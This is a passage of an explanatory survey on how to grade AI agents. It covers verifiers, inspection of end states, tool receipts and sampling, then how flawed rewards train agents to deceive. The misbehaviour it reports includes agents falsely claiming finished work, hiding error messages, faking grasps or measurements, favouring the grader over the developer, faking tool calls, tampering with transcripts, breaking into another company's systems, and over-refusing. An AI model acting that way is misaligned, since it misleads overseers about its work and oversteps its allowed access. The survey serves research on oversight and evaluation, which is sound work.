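A language model first writes the scoring criteria from the task alone. In an early version, a single model call both wrote and applied the criteria, and it tended to pick ones the agent had already met. The verifier then rates every screenshot for its relevance to each criterion and examines the few most relevant to each. WebJudge, the earlier judge from *An Illusion of Progress?*, picks one set of screenshots for the whole task, so it can leave out a screenshot that matters for only one criterion.

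The verifier scores the criteria twice, once from the text of the agent's actions and once with the screenshots, because a difference between the two scores can expose an invented claim. In one run, the agent reported that a model had improved a captioning score by 6.2%, but the abstract it had opened gave 2.8%. A separate step checks for side effects, such as a product left in the shopping cart when the user had only asked about delivery times. Grading a run with 47 screenshots took 65 model calls.

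The verifier reports two scores. The process score is the number of points earned divided by the number available, counting only criteria that applied. The outcome score is a yes-or-no judgement of whether a reasonable user would consider the task done. An agent that does everything right until a login page blocks it gets full marks for process but fails on outcome. On WebTailBench, a set of web tasks, GPT-5 succeeded on process in 63.5% of runs and on outcome in 39.9%.

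Rosset and colleagues compared the verifier's outcome verdicts with human labels, from their own experts on 140 runs and from outside annotators on 106. They also reran two earlier judges on GPT-5.2, the model their own verifier uses.

| Judge and model | False passes, in-house | False fails, in-house | False passes, outside | False fails, outside |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebVoyager judge, GPT-4o | 45% | 24% | 60% | 12% |
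| WebVoyager judge, GPT-5.2 | 10% | 44% | 28% | 18% |
| WebJudge, o4-mini | 22% | 33% | 40% | 12% |
| WebJudge, GPT-5.2 | 7% | 57% | 26% | 29% |
| Universal Verifier, GPT-5.2 | 1% | 32% | 8% | 31% |

The Universal Verifier makes far fewer false passes, but it rejects nearly a third of good runs. On the outside set, its pass rates for good and bad runs differ by 61 points, compared with 54 for the WebVoyager judge using the same model, a smaller advantage than the false-pass rates suggest. The verifier is most useful to someone who wants to collect only successful runs and is willing to lose some of them.

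Rosset and colleagues conclude that the verifier agrees with people about as well as people agree with each other. On the outside set, its kappa with the human outcome labels is 0.58, compared with 0.53 to 0.57 between annotators. But its kappa with the annotators was only 0.39 before they saw its verdict, and rose to 0.63 after they read its reasons. They changed 34 outcome judgements, 31 of them from success to failure. Some changes were corrections, such as when one annotator had credited an agent with finding a parcel shop's services because they sounded plausible, though no screenshot showed them. In other cases, the annotators may have deferred to a detailed explanation.

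The annotators saw the same recording as the verifier and could not see the websites' records. A false-pass rate of 1% therefore means the verifier rarely passes a run that a careful viewer of the recording would fail.

The contents of the recording also affect how often a grader can settle a run from the evidence. Sun and colleagues ran a version of their verifier on recorded web tasks. It could settle 33% of runs from screenshots alone, and 75% when they added accessibility trees, which are text descriptions of the elements on each page. Overall accuracy stayed at 80%, because the verifier used a first-impression judgement for the runs it couldn't settle.

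### Looking at the system after the run

A grader that can query the system doesn't need a complete recording. *AJ-Bench* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2026) measures how much this access helps. It has 155 tasks and 516 labelled runs from web research, files and databases, and office software. For the file, database and office tasks, it replays the agent's recorded actions to rebuild the end state, then lets a judge explore that state with tools.

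They report F1, a score that combines two kinds of error. If G is the number of good runs that the judge passes, then

F1 = 2G / (2G + false passes + false fails)

The F1 score runs from 0 to 1. Its formula doesn't include correctly rejected failures, so a judge can score quite well without rejecting anything. If half the runs are good, a judge that passes all of them scores 0.67.

With tools, GPT-5-mini improved from 0.59 to 0.72 and DeepSeek-V3.2 from 0.64 to 0.77, a gain of about 0.13 for each. Gemini 3 Pro Preview, a stronger model, scored 0.75 without tools, which was higher than GPT-5-mini's score with them but lower than DeepSeek-V3.2's.

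The gains varied a lot by task. GPT-5-mini gained 0.31 on PowerPoint tasks but only 0.02 on tasks in Postgres, a database system. This may be because a database transcript already contains the agent's queries and their results, while a list of clicks shows little about the finished slide. More rounds of interaction helped the judge in every category tested, but more time to reason did not consistently help.

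Replaying actions can rebuild the wrong state. Shi and colleagues therefore removed office tasks whose end state was not reproducible. In the migration, a replay on a server with more free disk space would produce a complete backup, and the judge would approve it even though the company doesn't have that file.

Two papers from October 2026 describe graders that inspect the end state, both named VeriCUA. The one by Sun and colleagues, from Google and the University of Hong Kong, gives an off-the-shelf model reading tools and strict rules of evidence. The other, by Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), trains a small model to decide what to check and when to stop, while a second model with fixed weights clicks through the live system for it.

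Wang and colleagues explain why a grader may get only one chance to inspect the result. Running the agent again may not reproduce its end state, two identical screenshots can hide different data, and clicking around to investigate can change the system. They found that choosing the right check mattered more than the size of the model. For a task that required notes on every slide, GPT-5.4's check was a comparison of all the slides, and it reached no verdict. The trained model looked for one slide without notes, which was enough to prove failure.

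Across three benchmarks, untrained judges using this method, ranging in size from 4 billion parameters to GPT-5.4, agreed with the official result in 68% to 70% of cases. The trained 4-billion-parameter model agreed in 74% of cases overall but only 63% on web tasks, even though Wang and colleagues had kept only runs whose result stayed the same in six repetitions.

### Attested and asserted evidence

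Sun and colleagues avoid the replay problem on Android by saving a snapshot of the device when the agent stops. Restoring it takes about fifteen seconds, so a grader can inspect the same end state repeatedly. Their tools can read files, databases and settings but can't write to them.

Every observation gets one of two labels. Attested evidence is an observation of the state itself, and asserted evidence is a record of what the agent intended or claimed. The software assigns the label according to the tool that made the observation, so the judging model can't promote a claim to a fact. It also records whether the observation concerns stored data or something temporary, such as the current screen. In the migration, the labels would work like this:

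| Observation | Label | What it can support |
|---|---|---|
| "I verified a full backup" | Asserted | Where to look |
| Screenshot taken just before the backup command ran | Asserted, for the result of the backup | What the agent was about to do |
| Screenshot of the customer site afterwards | Attested, temporary | What the site displayed at that moment |
| Query of the new database | Attested, stored | Which records it contains |

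The grader turns the instruction into a list of requirements and looks for evidence on each one. A requirement is met if one attested observation of stored data confirms it, and unmet if two separate checks refute it. The agent's own claims can suggest where to look but never settle a requirement. The task verdict then follows from fixed rules:

```
SUCCESS   every mandatory requirement is met
FAIL      at least one is unmet
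ABSTAIN   none is unmet, but at least one is unknown
```

The labels don't guarantee that a claim is true. Suppose the agent writes a file called `restore_test.log` containing the words "12,000 records restored". When a tool reads this file, the result is an attested observation, but it shows only that the file contains those words, so the grader still has to ask who wrote them.

Sun and colleagues tested their verifier on Android phone tasks (AndroidWorld), general desktop tasks (OSWorld) and scientific software (ScienceBoard). They compared it with the screenshot judge from their earlier comparison and with programs that a language model wrote to inspect the state for each task.

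| | AndroidWorld | OSWorld | ScienceBoard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Failures passed by the screenshot judge | 15.4% | 27.9% | 24.8% |
| Failures passed by the generated program | 16.9% | 25.9% | 21.7% |
| Failures passed by VeriCUA | 7.7% | 13.9% | 5.4% |
| Successes passed by the screenshot judge | 69.7% | 75.0% | 60.0% |
| Successes passed by the generated program | 84.8% | 78.1% | 72.5% |
| Successes passed by VeriCUA | 87.9% | 71.3% | 60.0% |
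| Runs that VeriCUA decided | 82% | 78% | 70% |
| Accuracy on those runs | 95.1% | 88.7% | 91.6% |

These figures count an abstention as a failure. On ScienceBoard, VeriCUA passed the same share of good runs as the screenshot judge but less than a quarter as many bad ones. The generated programs had full access to the state and still passed about a fifth of the bad runs, partly because they checked the wrong places. VeriCUA, by contrast, explores the application before it writes its checks. On OSWorld, Sun and colleagues attribute about 18 of VeriCUA's 28 false passes to errors in the official grading program. If they are right, VeriCUA's real false-pass rate there is closer to 5%.

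In one Android run, the user asked for one video and the agent recorded three. The other two graders passed the run, but VeriCUA found the extra videos in the phone's media store.

To measure how much reading stored data helps, Sun and colleagues also ran the verifier on AndroidWorld with only the screen. It reached a verdict on 45% of runs and passed 57.6% of the successful ones. With file and database reads as well, it reached a verdict on 82% and passed 87.9%. Both versions made three false passes. Every additional correct decision relied on a file or an application's stored data. In this test, lack of access mostly led the verifier to leave more runs undecided rather than make more errors, a safeguard unavailable to a judge that must always answer.

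### Rebuilding the state from tool calls

If nobody saved the end state, a language model can try to work it out from the record of tool calls. Chuang, Kulkarni and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Scalable Verifiable Reward*, did this at PayPal for simulated shopping and account tasks. Each scenario lists the starting facts and the expected final state. After every tool call, a model rereads the history and writes down what the database should now contain. When the agent asks to add $100 to a balance, the model changes the balance in its reconstructed state only if the tool's reply indicates success. An LLM judge then compares the final reconstructed state with the expected one.

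Reconstructing the state avoids the work of building a backend. AppWorld's simulated backend took about 100,000 lines of code and 14 months to build. The reconstruction also appears fairly accurate. Three annotators checked 50 of its updates and judged 92% correct by majority vote. In 82.7% of sampled conversations, two human experts and the LLM judge all agreed on whether the goal had been completed.

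But language models also simulated the tools in this study, and those simulated tools read from the reconstructed record, so there was no separate database to check it against. The 92% therefore measures how well the model follows a written history, not how well it predicts the contents of a real system.

A reconstruction of the migration shows what the state should be if every tool reply was true and complete. It would expose the second run, because that transcript contains a disk-full error. It would fail if the backup software dropped records without reporting an error, if a script did more than its output showed, or if another person changed the database during the run. A company can use reconstruction to find suspicious runs, but it should not treat the result as attested evidence.

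### Receipts from the tools

A receipt is a short record that a grader can match to one action. Zhang, Kweon and Han (2026), in *How Strongly Should Task State Influence an LLM Agent?*, used receipts to grade agents on simulated projects. To carry out a step, the agent writes a line with the step's completion code and a work-order number. A program looks for an exact match and ignores any claim in the surrounding prose. The work-order number is new for each request, so the agent can't reuse an old receipt.

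In the main test, the agent receives both the code and the number in its instructions. It can write a correct line without doing anything else, so the line shows only that it chose the right step at the right time. Zhang and colleagues also built a version with real tools, in which the tool itself stamps the work-order number into a workspace when it runs, providing evidence of an action outside the agent's text.

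The experiments also show why prose is a poor substitute. In some runs, the software refused actions that broke the project's rules. After 70 of 86 refusals, one of the smaller models wrote as if it had completed the work. When the software reported the refusal to it in the same turn, it did so in none of 89 cases. Exact matching also has a weakness, because the main scoring rule counted a code as an action even when the agent quoted it while declining to do the work.

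For the migration, the program that performs the test restore should issue the receipt. It could combine the job number, the backup file's checksum and the number of matching records with a secret key to produce a code. The agent could pass on the code but couldn't forge it. The assessor, or a service that holds the key, could then confirm that the program had tested that file and found 12,000 matching records.

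A receipt is useful only if the agent can't reach the key and the program issuing the receipt tests the right thing. A program that issues a receipt whenever the restore command finishes would certify even an incomplete backup. The assessor also has to match the checksum in the receipt to the backup the company still has.

### Planted defects and second parties

A grader can also test an agent's checking by planting a defect and seeing whether the agent finds it. In a rehearsal, the company could secretly remove one customer from a backup and ask the agent whether the backup restores in full. If the agent approves the file, it did not compare the records properly. Finding the missing customer would show that the agent could detect that kind of damage on that occasion, but not that it will run the same test on the live system.

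When a task consists of reading, the number of planted faults affects how reliably they reveal skipped files. Suppose an agent must review 80 files, and three of them each contain a planted fault that any reader would notice. An agent that opens only 11 files finds all three faults 0.2% of the time. But an agent that skips only eight files finds all three 73% of the time, and with ten planted faults it would still find them all in a third of reviews.

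Missing a planted fault doesn't prove that the agent skipped the file. In OverclaimBench, agents reported 83.2% of the planted faults whose lines they had received. At that rate, an agent that read everything would report all three planted faults only 58% of the time. An agent can also pass the test by searching for the typical form of a planted fault and ignoring everything else, so planted faults should resemble real ones. On live systems, someone has to remove the planted faults afterwards, which creates another risk.

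Confirmation from a second party can be stronger evidence if that party has seen the result itself. For example, a bank can confirm that a payment arrived, and a clinic can confirm that it moved an appointment. In tau2-bench, false claims were rare in the telecom tasks, where the customer could test the repair, though there may be other reasons for that.

In the migration, customers can confirm that the site works, but their reports give no evidence about the backup, however many there are. A storage provider can confirm the file's size and checksum, which shows that the file exists and hasn't changed, but not that it restores. An engineer can check that by restoring it, but one who only reads the agent's report and replies "looks good" is repeating the agent's claim. The assessor should therefore ask each person what they observed and how.

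### Inspecting a random sample

If checking every run is too expensive, the company can fully inspect some of them. It should choose them at random after the agent has finished, so that the agent can't prepare the inspected runs more carefully. It must also keep the end state of every run until it has made the choice.

Suppose the company inspects 50 migrations, chosen at random from several thousand, and finds 35 sound backups. It can estimate a success rate of 70%, plus or minus about 13 points. The estimate doesn't depend on how persuasive the reports are, but it assumes that the inspections are correct and that nobody swaps out an inconvenient run. Inspecting only suspicious runs will find more faults per hour, but those runs aren't representative of the rest. A company that wants to find faults quickly and also estimate the success rate can inspect some suspicious runs and keep a separate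 random sample for the estimate.

The company can use a random sample to estimate how often the agent succeeds, but not to determine whether a particular uninspected backup is good. It needs to know that before it deletes irreplaceable data, so it should inspect a critical migration directly.

Sampling inside a run has similar limits. If a backup holds only 7,400 of 12,000 customers, looking up 20 random customers will almost certainly expose the gap. If only 37 are missing, the company would have to look up about 930 to have a 95% chance of finding at least one, so a program might as well compare all 12,000.

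### The migration with only a report

A grader that has only the report should return "cannot tell" for both runs in the opening example. If the agent admits that the backup is incomplete, the grader can rule out success, because an agent has little reason to invent such a problem. But the report alone can't establish success. Asking the agent whether it is sure would only produce another claim that the grader can't check.

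The assessor should then ask for evidence on each requirement:

| Requirement | What to request | When to return "cannot tell" |
|---|---|---|
| The backup is sound | The file itself, or a receipt from a restore under an account the agent can't control | Only the agent's own log is available |
| The agent tested it before deleting the old data | A numbered server log of restores and deletions | The log has gaps, or the agent could edit it |
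| All records arrived | A checksum of the new customer table from the database host | Nobody saved a reference before the run |
| The site stayed up | Records from an outside monitoring service | The service checked too rarely to see a one-minute outage |
| The old copy is gone | A search of the old server's databases by its host | The host can list names but not search contents |
| Nothing else changed | Checksums of the other data from before and after | Nobody recorded the starting state |

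The backup file is the best place to start, because one test restore tells the two runs apart. If the file is unavailable, a missing restore log entry doesn't show that the backup is damaged. But if the server reliably logs every restore and has no entry from before the deletion, the agent broke the rule about testing the backup first, and the run fails whatever the file contains.

The grade for the whole run follows the same logic as VeriCUA's. The assessor should pass the run only when evidence from outside the agent supports every requirement. It should fail the run if reliable evidence refutes any requirement, even if other questions remain open. Otherwise, it should answer "cannot tell" and name the missing evidence. If the company saved no record of its other data before the run, the last requirement will always be unknown, and the assessor should say so instead of dropping the requirement.

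When the assessor answers "cannot tell", the company should keep any disk snapshots from before the deletion and not reuse the old server until the assessor can decide.

### What abstention does to a score

A grader that can abstain produces three numbers (passes, failures and abstentions), but a leaderboard usually shows only one. The AndroidWorld results show how much that one number depends on how the three are combined. The published percentages correspond to 74 runs, of which 33 succeeded, for a true success rate of 45%.

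| | Screen only | Screen, files and databases |
|---|---|---|
| Passed | 22 | 32 |
| Failed | 11 | 29 |
| Abstained | 41 | 13 |
| Score if abstentions count as failures | 30% | 43% |
| Score if abstentions are left out | 67% | 52% |
| Score if abstentions count as passes | 85% | 61% |

The screen-only grader could therefore give the same agent a score of 30% or 67% for the same work. Leaving out the abstentions assumes that the undecided runs succeed as often as the others. Here they didn't, since 28 of the 41 failed. The choice matters less when the grader has access to files and databases, because fewer runs are undecided.

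Counting abstentions as failures is cautious when collecting good runs, but it can make a published success rate too low. With abstentions counted as failures, VeriCUA's score on ScienceBoard was 18%, six points below the true rate.

Abstentions can also reverse a comparison between agents. Suppose Agent A completes 60 of 100 migrations and supplies a restore receipt or a record of the failure every time. Agent B completes 40, supplies receipts for those, and leaves no usable evidence for the other 60. If the company leaves out the undecided runs, A scores 60% and B scores 100%. Counting them as failures gives the right order in this case, but it would be unfair to an agent that did good work on systems that keep no logs.

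A published result should therefore give the number of passes, failures and abstentions, and the reasons for abstaining. If the verdicts are correct, the true success rate lies between the score that counts every abstention as a failure and the score that counts every abstention as a pass. If some verdicts are wrong, the true rate can fall outside that range. The earlier correction for a judge's error rates still applies, as long as abstentions are treated the same way in the checked sample as in the published score.

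Inspecting some of the undecided runs narrows the range. Suppose a grader passes 60 of 100 migrations, fails 10 and abstains on 30. The company picks 15 of the 30 at random, restores their backups and checks everything else, and finds that six succeeded. It can estimate that 12 of the 30 did, which gives an overall success rate of 72%, with a sampling margin of about five points. Without the inspections, the company could only have said the rate was between 60% and 90%.

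## What do agents learn when these grades are used as rewards?

A wrong grade misleads whoever reads it. If a developer also uses the grade as a reward, the mistake changes the agent too. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and receives a numerical reward for each attempt. Training then adjusts the model so that behaviour with higher rewards becomes more frequent.

Suppose the company trains its migration agent with a reward of 1 for reporting a verified backup and 0 for admitting a problem. The agent gets 1 whether it runs the test restore or skips it and claims to have run it. If it finds the disk full and says so, it gets 0. These rewards don't encourage testing, and they discourage the agent from reporting a failure. If the training also penalises long runs, the agent gets a higher reward for skipping the test than for running it.

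### An evaluator who sees only part of a run

Lang, Foote and colleagues (2024) analysed this problem for reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) in *When Your AIs Deceive You*. In RLHF, people compare pairs of runs, and a program infers from their choices what they value. The agent then trains on the inferred values.

In their model, a run passes through a sequence of states s, and its true value to the evaluator is the return G(s). The evaluator sees only the observations O(s), such as a log file, and forms a belief B about which sequences could have produced them. The return as the evaluator perceives it is the average over those possibilities:

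G_obs(s) = Σ B(s′ | O(s)) × G(s′), summed over every possible sequence s′

When the evaluator compares two runs, the probability of preferring the first is

σ( β × (G_obs(first) − G_obs(second)) )

where σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability, and β measures how consistently the evaluator picks the run that looks better. Standard RLHF assumes that the evaluator saw everything, so the program mistakes G_obs for G. Given enough comparisons, it trains the agent to maximise the average of G_obs.

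### Hiding an error message

In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver and may then try to install CUDA, Nvidia's software for running calculations on graphics chips. The evaluator reads only the log. The agent can add a short instruction to its command to discard any error message, so the log won't show that the installation failed.

The driver is worth 1 point and a working CUDA installation another 10. A failed installation loses 5 points, or 6 if the agent hides the failure, because the evaluator also penalizes concealment. The totals are therefore 11 for success, −4 for a failure shown in the log, −5 for a hidden failure and 1 for stopping after the driver.

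A log that mentions only the driver could mean that the agent stopped there or that it hid a failure. Suppose the evaluator thinks these equally likely. The log then looks worth −2, the average of 1 and −5. That is better than the −4 for an error the evaluator can read. If CUDA installs successfully half the time, the agent's three main options compare as follows:

| What the agent does after installing the driver | True average return | Return the evaluator perceives |
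|---|---|---|
| Stops | 1 | −2 |
| Tries CUDA and logs any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Tries CUDA and hides any error | 3 | 4.5 |

Training selects the last option, although it is worse than logging errors. The evaluator in this example already assigns a fairly high probability to a silent log concealing a failure, but with these values, hiding increases the reward unless that probability is above 83%.

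A more suspicious evaluator can create a different problem. Suppose CUDA would install successfully only one time in ten, so the agent should stop after the driver. If the evaluator is 90% sure that silence about CUDA means a hidden failure, it values stopping at −4.4. Attempting the installation and showing the result has a true average value of −2.5, which the evaluator estimates correctly. Training therefore produces an agent that attempts an installation it should have skipped, because the evaluator rates a visible failure higher than stopping and saying nothing about CUDA.

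### Deceptive inflation and overjustification

Lang and colleagues define these two faults by how far the evaluator misjudges a run. The overestimation error E⁺ is the amount by which G_obs exceeds G, and the underestimation error E⁻ is the amount by which G exceeds G_obs. Each is zero otherwise.

A policy, meaning a way of behaving, shows deceptive inflation relative to another policy if it raises both the average E⁺ and the average perceived return. It shows overjustification if it lowers the average E⁻ but also the average true return. The agent that hides errors shows deceptive inflation, and the agent that makes a futile attempt in the open shows overjustification. Neither definition requires an intention to deceive.

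Their main theorem assumes that each state always produces the same observation. It compares a policy that is best by true return but not by perceived return with one that is best by perceived return but not by true return. The second must show deceptive inflation, overjustification or both, relative to the first. The reason follows from an identity:

average G_obs = average G + average E⁺ − average E⁻

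The second policy has a higher perceived return than the first but a lower true return, so the gap between its perceived and true return is larger. Its E⁺ must therefore be higher or its E⁻ lower.

Under the theorem, partial observation does no harm if the policy that looks best is also the best one. The theorem also describes the best policy given unlimited comparisons, which real training may never reach. If the evaluator knew exactly how the agent behaves and reasoned perfectly, the average perceived return would equal the true average, but such an evaluator would hardly need to look at the runs.

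The model leaves out the agent's own statements about its work, which are the evidence that matters most in the migration. Lang and colleagues assume that observations depend only on the state of the environment, and not directly on the agent's actions. They mention an AI system that manages someone's money and falsely assures them that the money is growing, but exclude such cases from the analysis. To mislead the evaluator, the installing agent has to suppress an error message, but the migration agent only has to write that it verified the backup. How badly a false statement distorts the reward depends on how far the evaluator trusts it, which the model doesn't cover.

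### When the training program knows the blind spot

Developers could try to account for what the evaluator can't see when they train an agent. If they knew the evaluator's beliefs exactly, they could look for true returns that would explain the evaluator's choices, instead of treating the returns the evaluator perceives as the true ones.

Sometimes several sets of returns explain the evaluator's choices equally well. A successful CUDA installation produces the same log whether the agent would have shown or discarded any errors, and the evaluator values both versions at 11. An evaluator who thinks the two equally likely would make the same choices if the version that shows errors were worth 1 and the version that discards them were worth 21, because the average is still 11. More comparisons can't rule out this second set of values, and a program that settled on it would train the agent to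 conceal errors.

Lang and colleagues call this leftover uncertainty the ambiguity. A return fits all the choices if and only if it equals G plus a constant plus some G′, where some assignment of rewards to states produces G′, and G′ averages to zero under the evaluator's beliefs for every observation. In some tasks the only such G′ is zero, so the choices determine the return up to a constant, and a small error in the assumed beliefs causes only a small error in the inferred return.

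The paper tests the idea on four small simulated cases with an artificial evaluator. Standard training chose the wrong policy in all four. Training that accounted for the evaluator's beliefs chose the best policy in three, though the paper attributes one of those successes to luck. In the case in the table above, this training still produced an agent that hid errors. The test shows that the correction can work when the evaluator's beliefs are known exactly, but real people's beliefs rarely are.

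### Older versions of the problem

In a simple case from 2017, OpenAI trained a simulated robot hand to grasp objects using human comparisons of its behavior. The hand learned to hover between the camera and the object so that it only appeared to grasp it, which a second camera would have revealed.

Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described a harder version of the problem in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2021). They asked how to train an AI system that may have information about the state that no camera shows to report it truthfully, instead of saying what a human observer would believe. In 2023, Fabien Roger, Ryan Greenblatt and colleagues built datasets on measurement tampering, which means making the measurements show success without achieving the result. A detector has to separate real successes from cases where every measurement is positive but the result was not achieved. Their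 methods beat simple baselines on most datasets but left room for improvement.

Economists had studied the same difficulty in employment contracts. Bengt Holmström showed in 1979 that an additional signal about a worker's effort, even an imperfect one, can improve a contract. In 1991, he and Paul Milgrom analysed jobs with several tasks, some of which the employer can't measure. Tying pay closely to the measured tasks draws effort away from the others, so a fixed wage can be better. A teacher paid by test scores may neglect whatever the test omits. The migration agent's report corresponds to the measured task and the test restore to the unmeasured one. But the workers in these theories dislike effort and respond to pay, and a trained model may not have these traits. Researchers can therefore use the theories to decide what to look for in an agent, but not to establish what it has learned.

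### What training experiments have found

It is hard to tell from behaviour alone whether a model pursues the task or the grade, because both aims lead to the same actions whenever the grader rewards good work. *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) separated the two aims by changing what a model believes about its grader.

The researchers trained two copies of the same model on thousands of invented documents, such as news articles and internal memos. For one copy, the documents implied that the grader rewards finishing the task while OpenAI's leadership prefers honesty. For the other, they swapped the preferences. The documents described what each party wanted but not how AIs behave, because a model might imitate such a description. The researchers also kept the preferences out of the prompt, because a capable model might recognise that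 it was being tested.

They applied this to checkpoints (saved versions) from a training run of OpenAI's o3 that focused on capabilities and included no safety training. In one test, the model had to choose between keeping an explicit promise to be honest with a supervisor and breaking it to finish the task.

| Checkpoint | Broke the promise, if documents said the grader rewards completion | Broke the promise, if documents said the grader rewards honesty | Difference |
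|---|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

The late checkpoint already broke the promise at close to the 87% rate before it read any documents. Training it on documents that said the grader rewards completion therefore changed little, but documents that said the grader rewards honesty nearly stopped the behaviour. On the early checkpoint, both sets of documents lowered the rate well below its starting point, perhaps because they made honesty more prominent in general.

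The researchers also tested harmless choices of coding style across 14 coding evaluations. On average, models became more likely to side with the grader during training, though the strength of the trend varied by evaluation. Preferences between parties other than the grader changed little, which makes it less likely that later checkpoints simply absorbed the documents better. The researchers also trained three models, one each to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified the party each model had been trained to please.

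A separate comparison used the open-weight model gpt-oss-120b. A version trained to cheat on tests shifted an average of 86 points towards the grader's preference, compared with 33 for the unmodified model.

These experiments show that beliefs about the grader can change what a model does. The evidence that training increased this tendency in o3 is weaker, because it comes from checkpoints of a single run, with no comparison run trained on better rewards. The experiments support one step of the argument, that a model can learn to follow the grader against its developer's wishes. But they didn't vary how much of the system the grader could see, so they don't show that grading from outputs caused this.

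*Multimodal Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) comes closer to testing what a flawed reward does. For models trained with automated rewards, it compares each reward with an independent judgement of whether the answer was correct. In some settings, answers whose rewards had risen during training were more likely to be judged incorrect than answers in general, so training had favoured faulty answers. Some models refused harmless or ambiguous requests too often, and others settled on a template that earned high rewards whatever the input. But these experiments don't test agents' reports about hidden changes to a system.

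Human graders can produce a similar effect. Smyth and colleagues cite an earlier experiment in which RLHF made a model better at convincing evaluators without a matching gain in correctness. Lang and colleagues cite the same work as evidence that deception can emerge when evaluators have limited time.

### Explanations based on behaviour

In an April 2026 essay for Redwood Research, Ryan Greenblatt uses the term "apparent-success-seeking" for the tendency to try to appear to have done well, possibly at the expense of other aims. He thinks its main cause is the way developers reward models on tasks that are hard to check. Claude Opus 4.5 tended to skip the trickier parts of his projects, especially those that a program couldn't easily test, and often didn't mention that it had done so. He guesses that training had rewarded the model for leaving out parts that might visibly fail.

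He suspects this behavior comes from a mixture of learned habits that scored well in training and reasoning that excuses them, and he doesn't conclude that it is deliberately planned. He also says that in many of his examples it's unclear how much of the problem is due to limited ability.

Limited ability explains some unfinished work, since agents are most likely to fail at the hard parts of a project, but it explains false reports less well. In OverclaimBench, Smyth and colleagues had agents review collections of files. When models left a review incomplete, the more capable ones showed no sign of being less misleading than others in the same family. When Greenblatt asked an agent whether it had followed all its instructions, it typically admitted at once that it hadn't. This suggests that the information was available to the agent when it wrote its report, although the direct question may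 also have prompted it to look again.

Early stopping is another possible cause. Opus 4.5 often declared a task finished just before it reached its context limit. Greenblatt saw the problem in Opus 4.6 at around 500,000 to 700,000 tokens, although that model can hold a million. Training may have penalised long runs, or given no reward to runs that hit the limit. Smyth and colleagues cite controlled studies in which training on short tasks led agents to stop too soon even when they had more time. Early stopping would explain why work is missing, but not why the agent doesn't say that it stopped early.

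A habit of summarising could explain the silence. Most reports of finished work are confident lists of achievements, and a model that has learned this form may use it for unfinished work too. The habit might come from pretraining text, later rewards for impressive reports, or both. Compaction errors could also explain the silence, but this is less likely in OverclaimBench because its files fit within each proprietary model's context window.

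Smyth and colleagues offer two explanations of how rewards could produce overclaiming. In specification gaming, the evaluator can't distinguish real completion from a convincing report, so training rewards both. In goal misgeneralisation, every training task is easy enough that the model does the work it reports, so the reward never distinguishes doing the work from reporting it done. The model then reports work it hasn't done only when a later task is long or tedious. Graders that see more would address the first problem, and harder training tasks on which a false report lowers the reward would address the second.

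They didn't test either explanation. A direct test would train two copies of one model on the same tasks, rewarding one for its report and the other for the system state, and then compare how often each makes false claims on new tasks. If both made them equally often, the cause would probably be something the copies share, such as a habit of summarising. If the first copy made many more, that would be strong evidence that the reward was responsible.

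Greenblatt gave about a 70% chance that the behaviour he saw would be greatly reduced within a year on comparable tasks, and about a 45% chance that it would be almost gone. But he thought it very likely that similar behaviour would persist on tasks where experts disagree and programs can't check the result. If he is right, measurements on checkable tasks could improve while reports on tasks that are hard to judge stay unreliable.

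### Changing what earns a reward

The most direct remedy is to base the reward on the system state. In Lang and colleagues' model, the gap between perceived and true return disappears when the evaluator sees everything. The evidence for this remedy is mostly theoretical, and the remedy depends on checking the state correctly. An agent can learn to exploit a faulty check, and the gpt-oss-120b result suggests that training a model to cheat makes it follow graders more generally.

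Giving the grader the transcript helps only if the agent can't alter it. Smyth and colleagues relay METR's findings on a July 2026 incident in which OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Some agents expected the scorer to read their transcripts and tried ways of tampering with them. At least 96 of roughly 1,300 transcripts contained clear evidence of faked tool calls.

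A second remedy is to reward an agent for admitting failure. Suppose an accepted claim of success earns 1 and an admission earns h. The company inspects a share a of the runs, and a false claim that it catches earns −c. Admitting a failure pays better than hiding it when

h > 1 − a(1 + c)

With no inspections, h, the reward for admitting failure, would have to exceed 1, and the agent would then earn most by admitting failure every time, even after a perfect migration. If the company inspects one run in five and gives −1 for a false claim, h must exceed 0.6. If h is 0.65, an agent that gives up immediately earns that amount, while one that tries, succeeds 70% of the time and admits its failures averages about 0.9. Trying is therefore still better unless the effort outweighs the difference. With a penalty of −5, admitting failure is better than making a false claim even if the admission earns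 nothing, but the heavier penalty also falls on an agent that made an honest mistake.

OpenAI has tried a version of this remedy. According to Smyth and colleagues, OpenAI attributed o3's false claims about its own actions to graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful. It then trained models on impossible tasks and rewarded them for admitting failure. On such tasks, the developer knows that any claim of success is false without inspecting the system.

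OpenAI reported that this reduced the problem. But the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete OverclaimBench runs, and were misleading in 93.6%. This suggests that learning to admit that a task is impossible may not carry over to a task that is possible but tedious. It doesn't prove that the training failed, since nobody ran the same test on a version without that training.

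Højmark and colleagues give a reason to expect such limits. Training against a bad behaviour may teach a model only what graders reward in that setting, without changing its general tendency to follow the grader. Smyth and colleagues cite a related experiment in which a model that learned to cheat in coding tasks also began to misbehave more broadly. Standard safety training removed the broader misbehaviour in chat-like tests but not in agentic ones.

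The remaining option is to withhold the reward when the grader can't tell whether a run succeeded. Lang and colleagues suggest research on cautious methods for cases where the evaluator's choices leave the return uncertain, but they don't test one. If the company dropped undecided runs from training, a well-documented failure would earn 0 while a failure that left no evidence would go unpunished, so the agent could learn to leave fewer traces when something went wrong.

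Giving undecided runs 0 avoids this, because a success then earns a reward only when the agent can prove it. But it risks overjustification. In another of the installation examples, an agent facing a suspicious evaluator learns to produce a long log the evaluator would rather not read, just to prove that the installation worked. For the migration, a test restore and its log would be worth the extra work. For a routine change that anyone can undo, the agent might spend more time documenting the work than doing it.
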